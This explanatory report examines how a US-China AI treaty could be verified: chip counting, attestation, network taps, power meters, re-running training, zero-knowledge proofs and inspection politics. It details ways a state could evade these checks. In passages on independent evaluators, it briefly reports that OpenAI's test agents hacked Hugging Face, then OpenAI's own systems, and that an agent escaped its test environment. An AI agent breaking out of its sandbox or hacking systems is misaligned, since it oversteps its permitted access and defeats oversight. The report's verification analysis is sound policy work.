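Keeping secrets at a separate site works only for secrets that the job doesn't require, like the secret equipment the U.S. Navy removed from ships bound for Antarctica. It greatly reduces what inspectors learn while looking for hidden rooms, but it does almost nothing to protect weights and training methods from inspectors who have to check a training run.

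When a host moves its sensitive computers to a building that inspectors may not enter, it could also hide forbidden AI chips there. The Navy's codes posed no such risk, because they stayed far from the treaty area, where nobody could use them to build a secret base. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of the electricity data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so there would be a great many buildings that inspectors may not enter. Although separation makes ordinary inspections less intrusive, it therefore increases the need for challenge inspections.

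Scher and Thiergart think states could put AI chips at separate sites within one or two years, but they assume political will like that in the United States after September 11, 2001. Operators would need more land, staff and power connections. They would also lose some flexibility, because ordinary computers often work alongside AI chips. Military planners might object, since gathering the chips in a few known places makes them easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because other states could disable the chips if a party broke the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model it would be a disadvantage, because the inspecting state could expect to do better in a conflict. The added danger is probably modest for the largest data centers, whose locations are already well known.

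The later draft treaty is less strict than the earlier study. Under the draft, states would "aim to avoid" mixing AI chips with other computers, and according to its commentary, separating them may be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site. Separation still seems worthwhile for new buildings, because the operator has to choose a location anyway. AI chips last only a few years, so a rule that applied only to new installations would soon cover most of the world's computing power.

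### What to do with sites that already share a building

At an existing site, moving the smaller tenant will often be easiest. Moving a military office's ten racks out of a commercial data center costs much less than moving a cluster of 50,000 chips. Similarly, under the draft, owners of small clusters would move their chips into larger monitored sites and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

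If neither tenant can move, the operator could divide the building with a solid wall and give each side its own entrances, power connections, and network connections. Inspectors would enter only the AI side. They would still need some assurance about the other side, perhaps from its power use and an occasional look through a doorway.

Scher and colleagues also suggest giving inspectors less physical access, and relying more on automated monitoring, at sites that matter to national security. They acknowledge that other states might find this unfair. A host would also have a reason to call its most important cluster sensitive, so an agreement would need to limit how many chips could be covered by these lighter inspections. As a last resort, the host could switch off the AI chips at a site it refused to open fully. Inspectors can confirm that unplugged chips are idle without learning anything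 about them, but the owner can't use the chips in the meantime.

### If better algorithms matter more than chips

All of this assumes that inspectors can learn something important by counting chips. Kaplan's figures suggest that most of the recent gains at the leading laboratories came from better algorithms. If so, a host could admit inspectors, pass every count and still build much more capable models each year. The inspecting state would notice this and ask to see the code.

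Better algorithms also reduce the size of the cluster that inspectors have to find. If the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in two years. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 10,000-chip cluster would shrink to 100 chips in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or in about two and a half years at the sixfold rate that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates.

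A better method still needs chips to run on, so a count of chips limits how much computing a state can do. The state with more chips can also usually get more from a new method. These points show that counting is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

Another reply is to adjust the limits. The draft lets the head of the technical body lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years, and the cap of sixteen chips outside monitored sites to about two. Scher and colleagues accept that this can't go on for long, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and they don't want anyone to monitor those. Officials would also need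 to know how fast algorithms are improving, and the best evidence is in the laboratories' secret results. Each reduction would hurt someone's business too, and either the United States or China could block it.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, so that the limits don't have to fall so quickly. This is a better answer to the objection, but inspectors would have to see much more. Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the host would have to show the technical body all the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in person, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. They could not take away storage devices or data, but they could remember useful ideas they had seen. Foreign auditors would also work inside some organizations.

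The approved list might make this easier to accept, because if a company may use only techniques that every party already knows, its code contains fewer secrets for an inspector to learn. But the company would first have to disclose its best methods to get them onto the list, and a government that thinks it is ahead would probably object to that disclosure at least as much as to the inspectors.

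## Can equipment check what the chips did without revealing the model?

Inspectors can count chips to learn how much computing a state could do, but not what it did. To learn that, someone or something must examine the code, data and weights, which the host most wants to keep secret. An agreement could give this job to a machine that releases only a short answer, such as yes or no. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal version in which the host proves that all its computations followed the rules and reveals nothing else. This would remove the trade-off between transparency and security. They expect every real system to fall short of this ideal, but think serious efforts could approximate it.

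*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions. Did the declared computations happen as declared? Did they follow the rules? Did the known chips do anything else? Are there hidden chips? A cheater will exploit the weakest check, so verification needs good answers to all four. Equipment can help most with the first three, while finding hidden chips depends more on inspectors, supply records and intelligence agencies.

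Many of the methods use a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. A common type is 32 bytes long, whether the file is a one-page letter or a terabyte of weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. A host can therefore hand over the hash and keep the file. If the host later produces an altered file, its hash won't match the one handed over.

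| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What someone must trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Code, data and weights inside the chip | A signed statement of what ran | The chip's designer, maker and secret keys | Available in some AI chips, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network recording | A copy of the data on the cables | Hashes | The recorder, and the absence of other routes out | Parts exist, and engineers are testing early systems |
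| Power and other measurements | Electricity, heat or radio emissions | A rough estimate of activity | The meter, and assumptions about energy use | Meters exist, but the estimates are loose |
| Re-running samples | Records of a computation | A verdict | The sealed computers that do the re-running | Prototypes for running finished models, research for training |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same records, on the host's own computers | A proof that anyone can check | The mathematics and the software | Demonstrated on mid-sized models at high cost, research for training |

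### Signed statements from the chips

Attestation relies on features that chip makers build in. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could log each job and sign a certificate containing the hashes of the code, the data and the resulting model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. The inspecting state could supply a secret safety test and the host its secret model, and both would see only the score. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried such testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that develops privacy software.

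A host could hand over only genuine certificates and still withhold some. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued. If a chip's count is 412 and the host hands over only 411 of its certificates, the inspecting state knows that one is missing.

The harder problem is that a signature can be trusted only if the key behind it has stayed secret. American inspectors would have to trust chips from Huawei, and Chinese inspectors chips from NVIDIA. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip after it leaves the factory, and the methods that come closest would destroy it. Existing products have flaws too. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but others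 are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a workshop co-hosted by the research organization FAR.AI. Its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), adds that current Confidential Computing gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. The technology is also typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Attestation could still be very useful between a company and an auditor who both trust the chip maker. Rival governments have no chip maker that they all trust, and the host would have the chips in its own building for years.

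### Recording what goes in and out

A separate device can record what the chips send and receive, so the inspecting state doesn't have to trust the chips. Most connections in a data center are optical fibers, and a splitter can send a copy of the light to a recorder called a network tap. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends them to the inspecting state, while the host keeps the traffic itself. Months later, the inspecting state can pick some of the hashes, and the host must feed the matching data into a sealed facility for checking.

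The host will suspect the tap of sending more than hashes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya, proposes more splitters to address this. One gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends, so the host can calculate the same hashes and compare. The host's own equipment then retransmits the message, which removes anything hidden in the timing or the light. Another splitter lets the inspecting state confirm that the host hasn't changed the content. Both sides must trust the splitters, but these contain no electronics and are fairly simple to inspect.

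A tap makes it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building without leaving a record, though it doesn't prevent the computation itself. A model confined to the building is much less useful. This works only if guards, cameras and sensors ensure that there is no other way to get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus some inexpensive parts.

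Taps are easiest to use on the links between a group of chips and the outside world, which carry users' questions and the model's answers. Training produces far more traffic inside the cluster. A link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so a tap there could keep only random samples of the traffic. The links between individual chips are faster still, and Baker and colleagues think tapping them would require new hardware.

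Training across several data centers is particularly hard to check because the links between them carry huge amounts of data over long distances. Cankaya expects this to matter little, since future clusters will probably be large enough to train a model at one site. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume instead that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Their assumption is safer for a treaty, since a cheater might spread training out on purpose.

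### What can a power meter show?

Every operation uses energy, so readings from a meter on the power cable give some upper limit on how much computing the chips could have done. The meter is separate from the chips, and the host can't change its readings with software. The readings also reveal very little about the model, which participants at the AViD workshop considered an advantage where states worry about commercial secrets.

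A power record limits hidden computing only loosely, because the energy an operation uses depends on the type of arithmetic, the numbers involved and the chip's settings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these effects on NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip. They calculated how much hidden computing a power record would fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared type of arithmetic.

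In the worst case the share was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid a share of at least 0.41. Under the assumptions most favorable to the inspecting state, including the ability to re-run the declared work, the share fell to 0.059.

If the same shares applied to 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about one day, three days and 20 days respectively. So even in the best case, a large site could commit a serious violation within a month without being detected. Power readings are more useful for catching careless cheating and supporting other methods than as a check on their own.

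### Whose computer does the checking?

A machine that re-runs part of a computation needs the host's code, data and weights, so the two governments have to agree on where the machine is located and who controls it.

Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters". The inspecting state would supply and secure the computers, and the host would guard the room and control what left it. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and secure together. The host would send its secrets there encrypted, and nobody could see the data being processed. Many governments would probably hesitate to let their best model leave the country, even encrypted.

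The low-trust design keeps the secrets in the host's building. A sealed room there holds three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. All three run the same check on the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their results match. Each side relies on its own cluster, whereas a warhead information barrier required both sides to trust one box. The host also sees a copy of everything that leaves the room. But every monitored data center would need such a room, and each room would add another place where secrets could leak.

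### Re-running a declared training run

Suppose a host declares a training run of 5 × 10^23 operations, which the draft treaty would allow with approval and monitoring. At half their peak speed, 2,000 H100s would finish it in a little under six days.

Before the run, the host hands over hashes of its code, settings and training data. The two sides also jointly generate the random numbers that determine the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Baker and colleagues consider this a powerful protection, because the host would find it much harder to invent a false history for a run when someone else has influenced how it begins.

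During the run, the host saves a snapshot of the model every 50 seconds and sends its hash to the inspecting state. This divides the run into 10,000 stretches. The hashes total only 320 kilobytes, but the host also has to store the snapshots. At a terabyte each, they would take up 10,000 terabytes, which is expensive but possible.

After the run, the two sides draw 300 stretches at random. The host couldn't have known which ones they would draw, and it can no longer change the records. For each stretch, the host loads the first snapshot, the data and the code onto the computers in the sealed room, which check them against the hashes. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the host fails. Otherwise, the computers repeat the 50 seconds of training and compare their result with the host's next snapshot.

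When all 300 comparisons are done, the room releases only "pass" or "fail", and the operators wipe its memory. A cluster of 64 H100s would need about five and a half days for the re-running, roughly as long as the original run. The re-running takes 3 percent as much computing as the original run, or 9 percent if three parties each do it separately.

Sampling records works much like sampling chips. With 300 checks, the chance of missing all k false records is about 0.97 to the power k.

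| False records out of 10,000 | Chance of catching at least one with 300 checks | With 1,000 checks | With 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 percent) | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 (0.1 percent) | 26% | 65% | 97% |
| 1 (0.01 percent) | 3% | 10% | 30% |

A hundred false stretches could hide about 5 × 10^21 operations, half the amount at which the draft's monitoring begins. For a limit on computing, 300 checks are therefore enough. But a single false record can matter out of proportion to its size, and random sampling would usually miss it. Baker and colleagues want to add cheap automatic tests that cover every record. They warn that researchers have tested these protections in only a few experiments, and that someone may find a way around them.

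Checking takes less computing when the run is divided into shorter stretches. With 1,000 stretches instead of 10,000, a sample of 300 would repeat 30 percent of the run instead of 3 percent. The number of checks needed for a given level of confidence hardly depends on how much computing a country does, so checking takes up a smaller share of the computing as data centers grow.

Passing this test shows that the declared run took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. In a 30-day month, 2,000 H100s at half speed can do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, and the declared run accounts for only a fifth of them. The rest would be enough for two forbidden runs. The host would have to explain that time with other declared work or show that the chips were idle, and the inspecting state would need network or power records to test the explanation. This is difficult because, as Baker and colleagues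 note, the share of a chip's capacity that goes to useful work can range from under 1 percent to around 90 percent.

### Why two honest runs give different numbers

Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip splits large sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can vary with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles at once.

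These small differences build up over a long training run, and different starting weights make an even bigger difference. *SciCheck* (2026), a paper on checking whether someone trained a model as claimed, explains that two runs with the same procedure but different random starts end with different but equally valid weights, so nobody can check a whole run against one correct answer. However, rerunning a few steps from a known snapshot with known data gives the same result apart from rounding, which is why the host in the example has to save so many snapshots.

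The sealed room could accept results that are nearly the same, but somebody must decide how large a difference to allow. If the margin is so tight that an honest stretch fails once in 1,000 checks, an honest host has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. A wider margin produces fewer false alarms but makes cheating harder to detect.

Another solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya did this for inference (running a finished model). If the host records details such as the software version and the number of requests in each batch, a program can repeat the calculation down to the last bit, even on a different type of NVIDIA chip. The rounding errors are then evidence about which hardware and software the host used.

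Training is harder to check than inference. A reader of the low-trust design objected that one unpredictable component in the software would prevent an exact match, and that keeping everything predictable would slow down honest work. Cankaya replied that predictable results are already normal for inference, and that developers have reason to want them in training because they make it more stable. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Imitating one chip on another can also be extremely slow. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it takes around 10,000 times the original computation, which would rule it out for the 300 stretches in the example.

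The sealed room would therefore probably need the same type of chip as the host uses, even if the inspecting state doesn't trust that chip. Cankaya suggests giving the chip only the inputs, so that a rigged chip can't simply repeat the host's claimed result. A much simpler trusted device would hold the claimed result and compare it with the chip's output.

False alarms are also a political problem. A mismatch could mean cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software. Inspectors who treat every mismatch as a violation will soon destroy the agreement, but if they get used to dismissing mismatches, the checks will stop deterring anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest that the response could escalate from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, and then to a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Cankaya agrees that the parties need to settle such a procedure in advance,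 but leaves it out of the draft.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The warhead researchers adapted the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the host prove a statement without giving the inspecting state's equipment access to its secrets. The host could prove, for example, that a model with a particular hash gave a particular answer. The host still decides what to compute, but it has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement.

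However, the proofs are slow to produce. The zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 word fragments, according to figures in the low-trust design. At half its peak speed, the chip could run that pass in about a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call the overhead of existing systems prohibitive for large models and propose lighter proofs.

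Checking only a sample of requests makes the burden more manageable. Cankaya imagines 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Another 100 chips used only to make proofs could check about 11,000 of those requests a day. If no proof failed that day, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.028 percent of all requests broke the rules. Cankaya estimates that each proof for a model 100 times larger would take only ten times as much computation, but this estimate extends a trend well beyond the models anyone has tested.

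The same approach would not yet work for the training example. If the overhead were similar, proving 300 stretches would take about 70 times as much computing as the whole run. Dividing the run into stretches a tenth as long would reduce that to seven times, still far too much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cryptographic proofs of training as needing more research. Participants at the AViD workshop were more hopeful about inference, where the overhead of proofs has fallen over the past two years and real-time proofs for leading models look increasingly plausible.

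Standard proof systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture (how many layers it has and how they fit together), which may also be secret. The proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so getting the two to agree exactly is an open problem.

A proof can only settle a question that someone has put in mathematical terms. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that assesses whether an employee is fit for work, where checking the answer takes a doctor's judgment. Under an AI treaty, a proof could show that a training run stayed below 10^24 operations, but it couldn't show whether the resulting model is too dangerous to release, because that also takes judgment.

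### How much could leak through the answer?

Any channel out of the sealed room could carry secrets if someone had rigged the equipment to send them, and the channel's capacity limits how much could leak. At 1,000 bits a day, a terabyte of weights would take 8 billion days to get out, but a training idea that fits in 500 bytes would take four days.

| Most that can leave | A terabyte of weights | 100 megabytes of code | An idea in 500 bytes |
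|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit a day | 22 billion years | 2 million years | 11 years |
| 1,000 bits a day | 22 million years | 2,200 years | 4 days |
| 1,000 bits a second | 250 years | 9 days | 4 seconds |

Even a fairly leaky room would protect the weights, but to protect algorithmic secrets it would have to release almost nothing, perhaps one word a day. Some secrets are even shorter, such as the five-letter name of a weak encryption method. That name takes up about 40 bits, which could get out in about an hour at 1,000 bits a day, or in 40 days at one bit a day.

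These are worst cases. The inspecting state usually learns very little from an honest verdict, because everyone expects the host to pass. If the chance of a pass is 99.9 percent, the verdict carries about a hundredth of a bit of information on average. But rigged equipment can send a bit by failing on purpose. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating, and to release results in batches or at random times so that the timing reveals nothing.

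The choice of questions matters as much as the number of bits. Suppose a secret training setting lies between 0 and 1, and the inspecting state may ask whether the setting is above any number it chooses. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so twenty answers would reveal the setting to about one part in a million. The host therefore has to approve the questions in advance. The low-trust design is attractive partly because inspectors could go back to old records with new software as the rules change or as they learn what to look for, but the host would want to examine each new program before it ran.

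Daley proposes a general standard for such systems, called filterability. The equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to verify what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says this work does not show that a whole inspection system could do the same against a hostile state.

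### How soon could states use these methods?

Baker and colleagues base their conclusions on the literature and 18 expert interviews. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and external sensors combined with re-running computations. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group.

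In early 2025, most of the technical problems on their list were getting little or no attention. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one type of monitoring device, and $2 million to $10 million more announced in 2025 for hardware methods in general. These sums are tiny next to the price of a large cluster, so low spending may partly explain the slow progress up to then.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. The researchers judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less optimistic about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

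Cankaya aims for a system that can be installed in weeks or months, uses parts that are already available, and costs less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent. These are design goals, and nobody has yet built the whole system. The estimates of months in both works cover the equipment but not the negotiations over who may install it.

Some parts of such a system now exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects from 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its findings, including failures. These are the developers' own descriptions, but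 Lucid's testbed may be more informative than an ordinary demonstration because the attackers are independent.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working program that hashes and signs a training job's records so that others can check them later. It handles only simple models that classify or predict from tables and images. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that re-runs a model's answers despite rounding differences. According to the workshop summary, Anthropic has promised a prototype that would tie each answer to a particular set of weights.

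Most of this progress concerns finished models, partly because companies have commercial reasons to want it. A customer may want proof that it is getting the model it paid for, and a developer may want to know if an insider has tampered with one. Companies have less reason to want proof that a training run stayed below a limit. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. Under an agreement that restricts training, inspectors would then discover some violations only after the forbidden model existed, when its owner could already have copied it.

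## Would rival governments accept such inspections?

A government still has to let somebody install a monitoring device, even if the device reveals little. AI companies already admit some outsiders, and a few authorities can demand access by law, but none of these outsiders works for a rival state.

### What outsiders may already see

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Act's confidentiality rules require officials to protect trade secrets, request only data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it.

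The Commission is a foreign authority to an American company, so these powers are probably the closest existing equivalent to a treaty inspector's. But Europe is an ally, and a company that found the Commission's demands intolerable could stop selling there. The evaluation power also concerns the model, and officials can use most of it without physical access to the chips. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest developers of advanced models, but those auditors will answer to American courts.

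Other outsiders come by invitation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total, took no payment, and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

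OpenAI also limited them to examining the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to fix the problem. A treaty inspector could hardly accept such terms, because a host that chooses the dates can exclude a violation.

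METR had longer at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) adds that METR could not assess how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, and could not publish the company's own view of its progress on fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs. METR's estimate of how much research had sped up still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks.

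Access like this is still worth having. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low, but considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some information, such as how much computing the company uses, is too commercially sensitive to publish, so evaluators will see it and report their conclusions.

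Outsiders can therefore examine a laboratory closely without stopping its work, and can publish conclusions the company may not like. But this is weak evidence about rival governments, because the companies chose these outsiders and could edit what they published. An evaluator that leaked a secret would also probably never be allowed into a laboratory again, while a rival government might promote an inspector who brought home a better training method.

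### Daley's feedback loop

In an article comparing AI monitoring with nuclear arms control, Daley explains why a rival might refuse even fairly narrow access. Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other side monitor it. A jointly governed technical office would receive records of chip use, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for managed access when the two didn't match. Both countries could keep developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was building.

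If the host fears that its records will reveal more than whether it complies, it hands over fewer of them, which leaves the inspecting state less certain of its compliance. Politicians and officials in that state, whose approval the treaty needs, cite the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which gives the host more to fear.

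AI strengthens this loop, because better software for spotting forbidden runs can also extract more secrets from the same records, including old records. The host therefore has to judge each disclosure by the most damaging thing anyone might eventually learn from it. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

Better analysis widens the room for a deal only if it improves detection by a larger factor than it increases what inspectors learn about other things. In the simplified example of an AI laboratory under managed access, inspectors needed access of at least 0.5 and the host would tolerate up to 0.8. Suppose new software makes inspectors 20 percent more likely to catch a cheat at any level of access, but doubles what they learn about other things. They now need access of only about 0.42, but the host will tolerate no more than 0.4, so the deal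 fails.

Domestic opponents can also exploit doubts that have some basis. During the test-ban debates, scientists pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and what other traces the test would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that favored a cheater and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Someone will surely make the same argument about training runs spread over dozens of small sites.

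Daley describes a plausible mechanism without showing how strong it is. The loop need not escalate, since each round of demands could be smaller than the last. At Votkinsk, new procedures settled the dispute over the American scanner, and the scanning continued for years. But a picture of part of a missile canister probably didn't become much more revealing with age, whereas a decade of data center records might.

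### What filterability can and cannot do

Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means keeping evidence of compliance separate from everything else. In practice, the technical office would have to state in advance what each device could reveal. Testers would then try to extract more, by asking the same question many times or by combining the answers with other sources. The office could keep data only for a limited time, and the host could audit how the office had handled it. In the calculation above, these measures would reduce what inspectors learn beyond compliance without making them worse at catching cheats.

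Even a good filter will let some information leak, and it can't control what an intelligence agency works out from satellite pictures and job advertisements. The host also has to monitor the filter, so the two sides will argue about that too. Daley expects filterability to slow the loop but not break it.

Two further proposals address the politics. One is to test claims about cheating under conditions both sides have agreed on beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication, so that opponents find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal is close. The other is to start joint testing before governments take firm positions. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban and developed much of what became its verification system, but that took two decades. AI models change far too quickly for that, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing,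 which could begin unofficially.

### Who has the most to lose?

The leading country has a reason to refuse inspections because its laboratories hold the methods others want. Daley adds that it could have a reason to refuse even if nothing leaked. If a lead in AI gave a lasting and decisive advantage, giving rivals advance warning would weaken that advantage, so a country confident of winning would have no reason to do it. Inspections make sense for a leader that doubts its lead will last or fears what a surprised rival might do. A country that is behind gains more from the warning, but it may suspect that an agreement is meant to keep it behind.

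An open society usually has less to lose from inspection than a closed one, but with AI models the reverse is partly true. China's DeepSeek publishes its weights and describes many of its methods, so an inspector who saw them would learn little, whereas the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs secret. Each government could therefore sincerely believe that it was giving up more than the other.

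Companies and their governments also want different things. If an inspector took one of Anthropic's training methods, Anthropic would bear most of the commercial loss, while everyone would share the security benefits of a treaty. But a treaty would also bind a company's competitors. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time in September 2026 after an agent escaped its test environment, and it says this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company that expects to pause anyway might accept inspectors if that made its rivals pause too. Its government could still refuse on national security grounds, since it may regard the company's most capable models as a military asset.

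### Would a neutral inspectorate help?

Inspection by an international body would at least keep the rival's own officials out of the building. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of the mechanisms. In treaties with more members, an international institution does the inspecting in 47 percent. This is partly because 100 members would have to arrange 9,900 pairings if each inspected every other. Accused states also find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

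These figures suggest that the United States and China would inspect each other under an agreement between the two alone. But the data also show that states turn to institutions to handle accusations. Chennery and colleagues count nine mechanisms for challenges among the 21 that institutions run, compared with four among the 78 that states run themselves. They recommend that governments oversee the laboratories directly in the near term while preparing an international inspectorate. These percentages cover only treaties that states signed, so they can't show whether a neutral body would have saved negotiations that failed.

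Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organization that would deal with industry as the OPCW does and use technology modeled on the nuclear test ban's worldwide sensor network. It would mostly monitor continuously from a distance, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use, and whatever information companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and would visit others when the data looked odd or a member asked.

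The most original part of the proposal is an automatic challenge, in which an anomaly in the computing data would trigger an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. This could get around the reluctance that has kept members of the Chemical Weapons Convention from ever requesting a challenge inspection. It would also produce false alarms, leading to about 37 unnecessary inspections a year if the network took one reading a day at each of 1,000 sites and wrongly flagged one in 10,000. Members would soon want a committee to review the alarms, and the committee could bring back the politics that the trigger was meant to avoid.

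Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Higher salaries alone could fix this. Two hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, less than the price of 10,000 H100s in 2025. Staff turnover is a harder problem. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, and an AI inspectorate with the same rule would regularly send people who had seen inside several countries' laboratories back to an industry eager to hire them.

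Governments would also have to trust the inspectorate not to leak secrets or let spies in, and they have reason to doubt this because the CIA used the UN inspections in Iraq to spy. A body that holds secrets from many countries also attracts thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and spent its credits on public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An inspectorate with training records from both superpowers would be a much more attractive target, and its attackers would be much more capable.

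### Support for limits is not consent to inspection

In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024), the political scientist Weisiger argues that rivals can get stuck long before they discuss inspectors, because a government that seems eager for a deal invites its rival to demand concessions elsewhere, and any deal an American president made would face opposition in Congress. Serious talks began only after the Cuban Missile Crisis made the danger of nuclear war vivid, while later false alarms may have changed little. Weisiger was writing about nuclear weapons, but the point about false alarms may also apply to the AI incidents of 2026, which caused alarm without a catastrophe.

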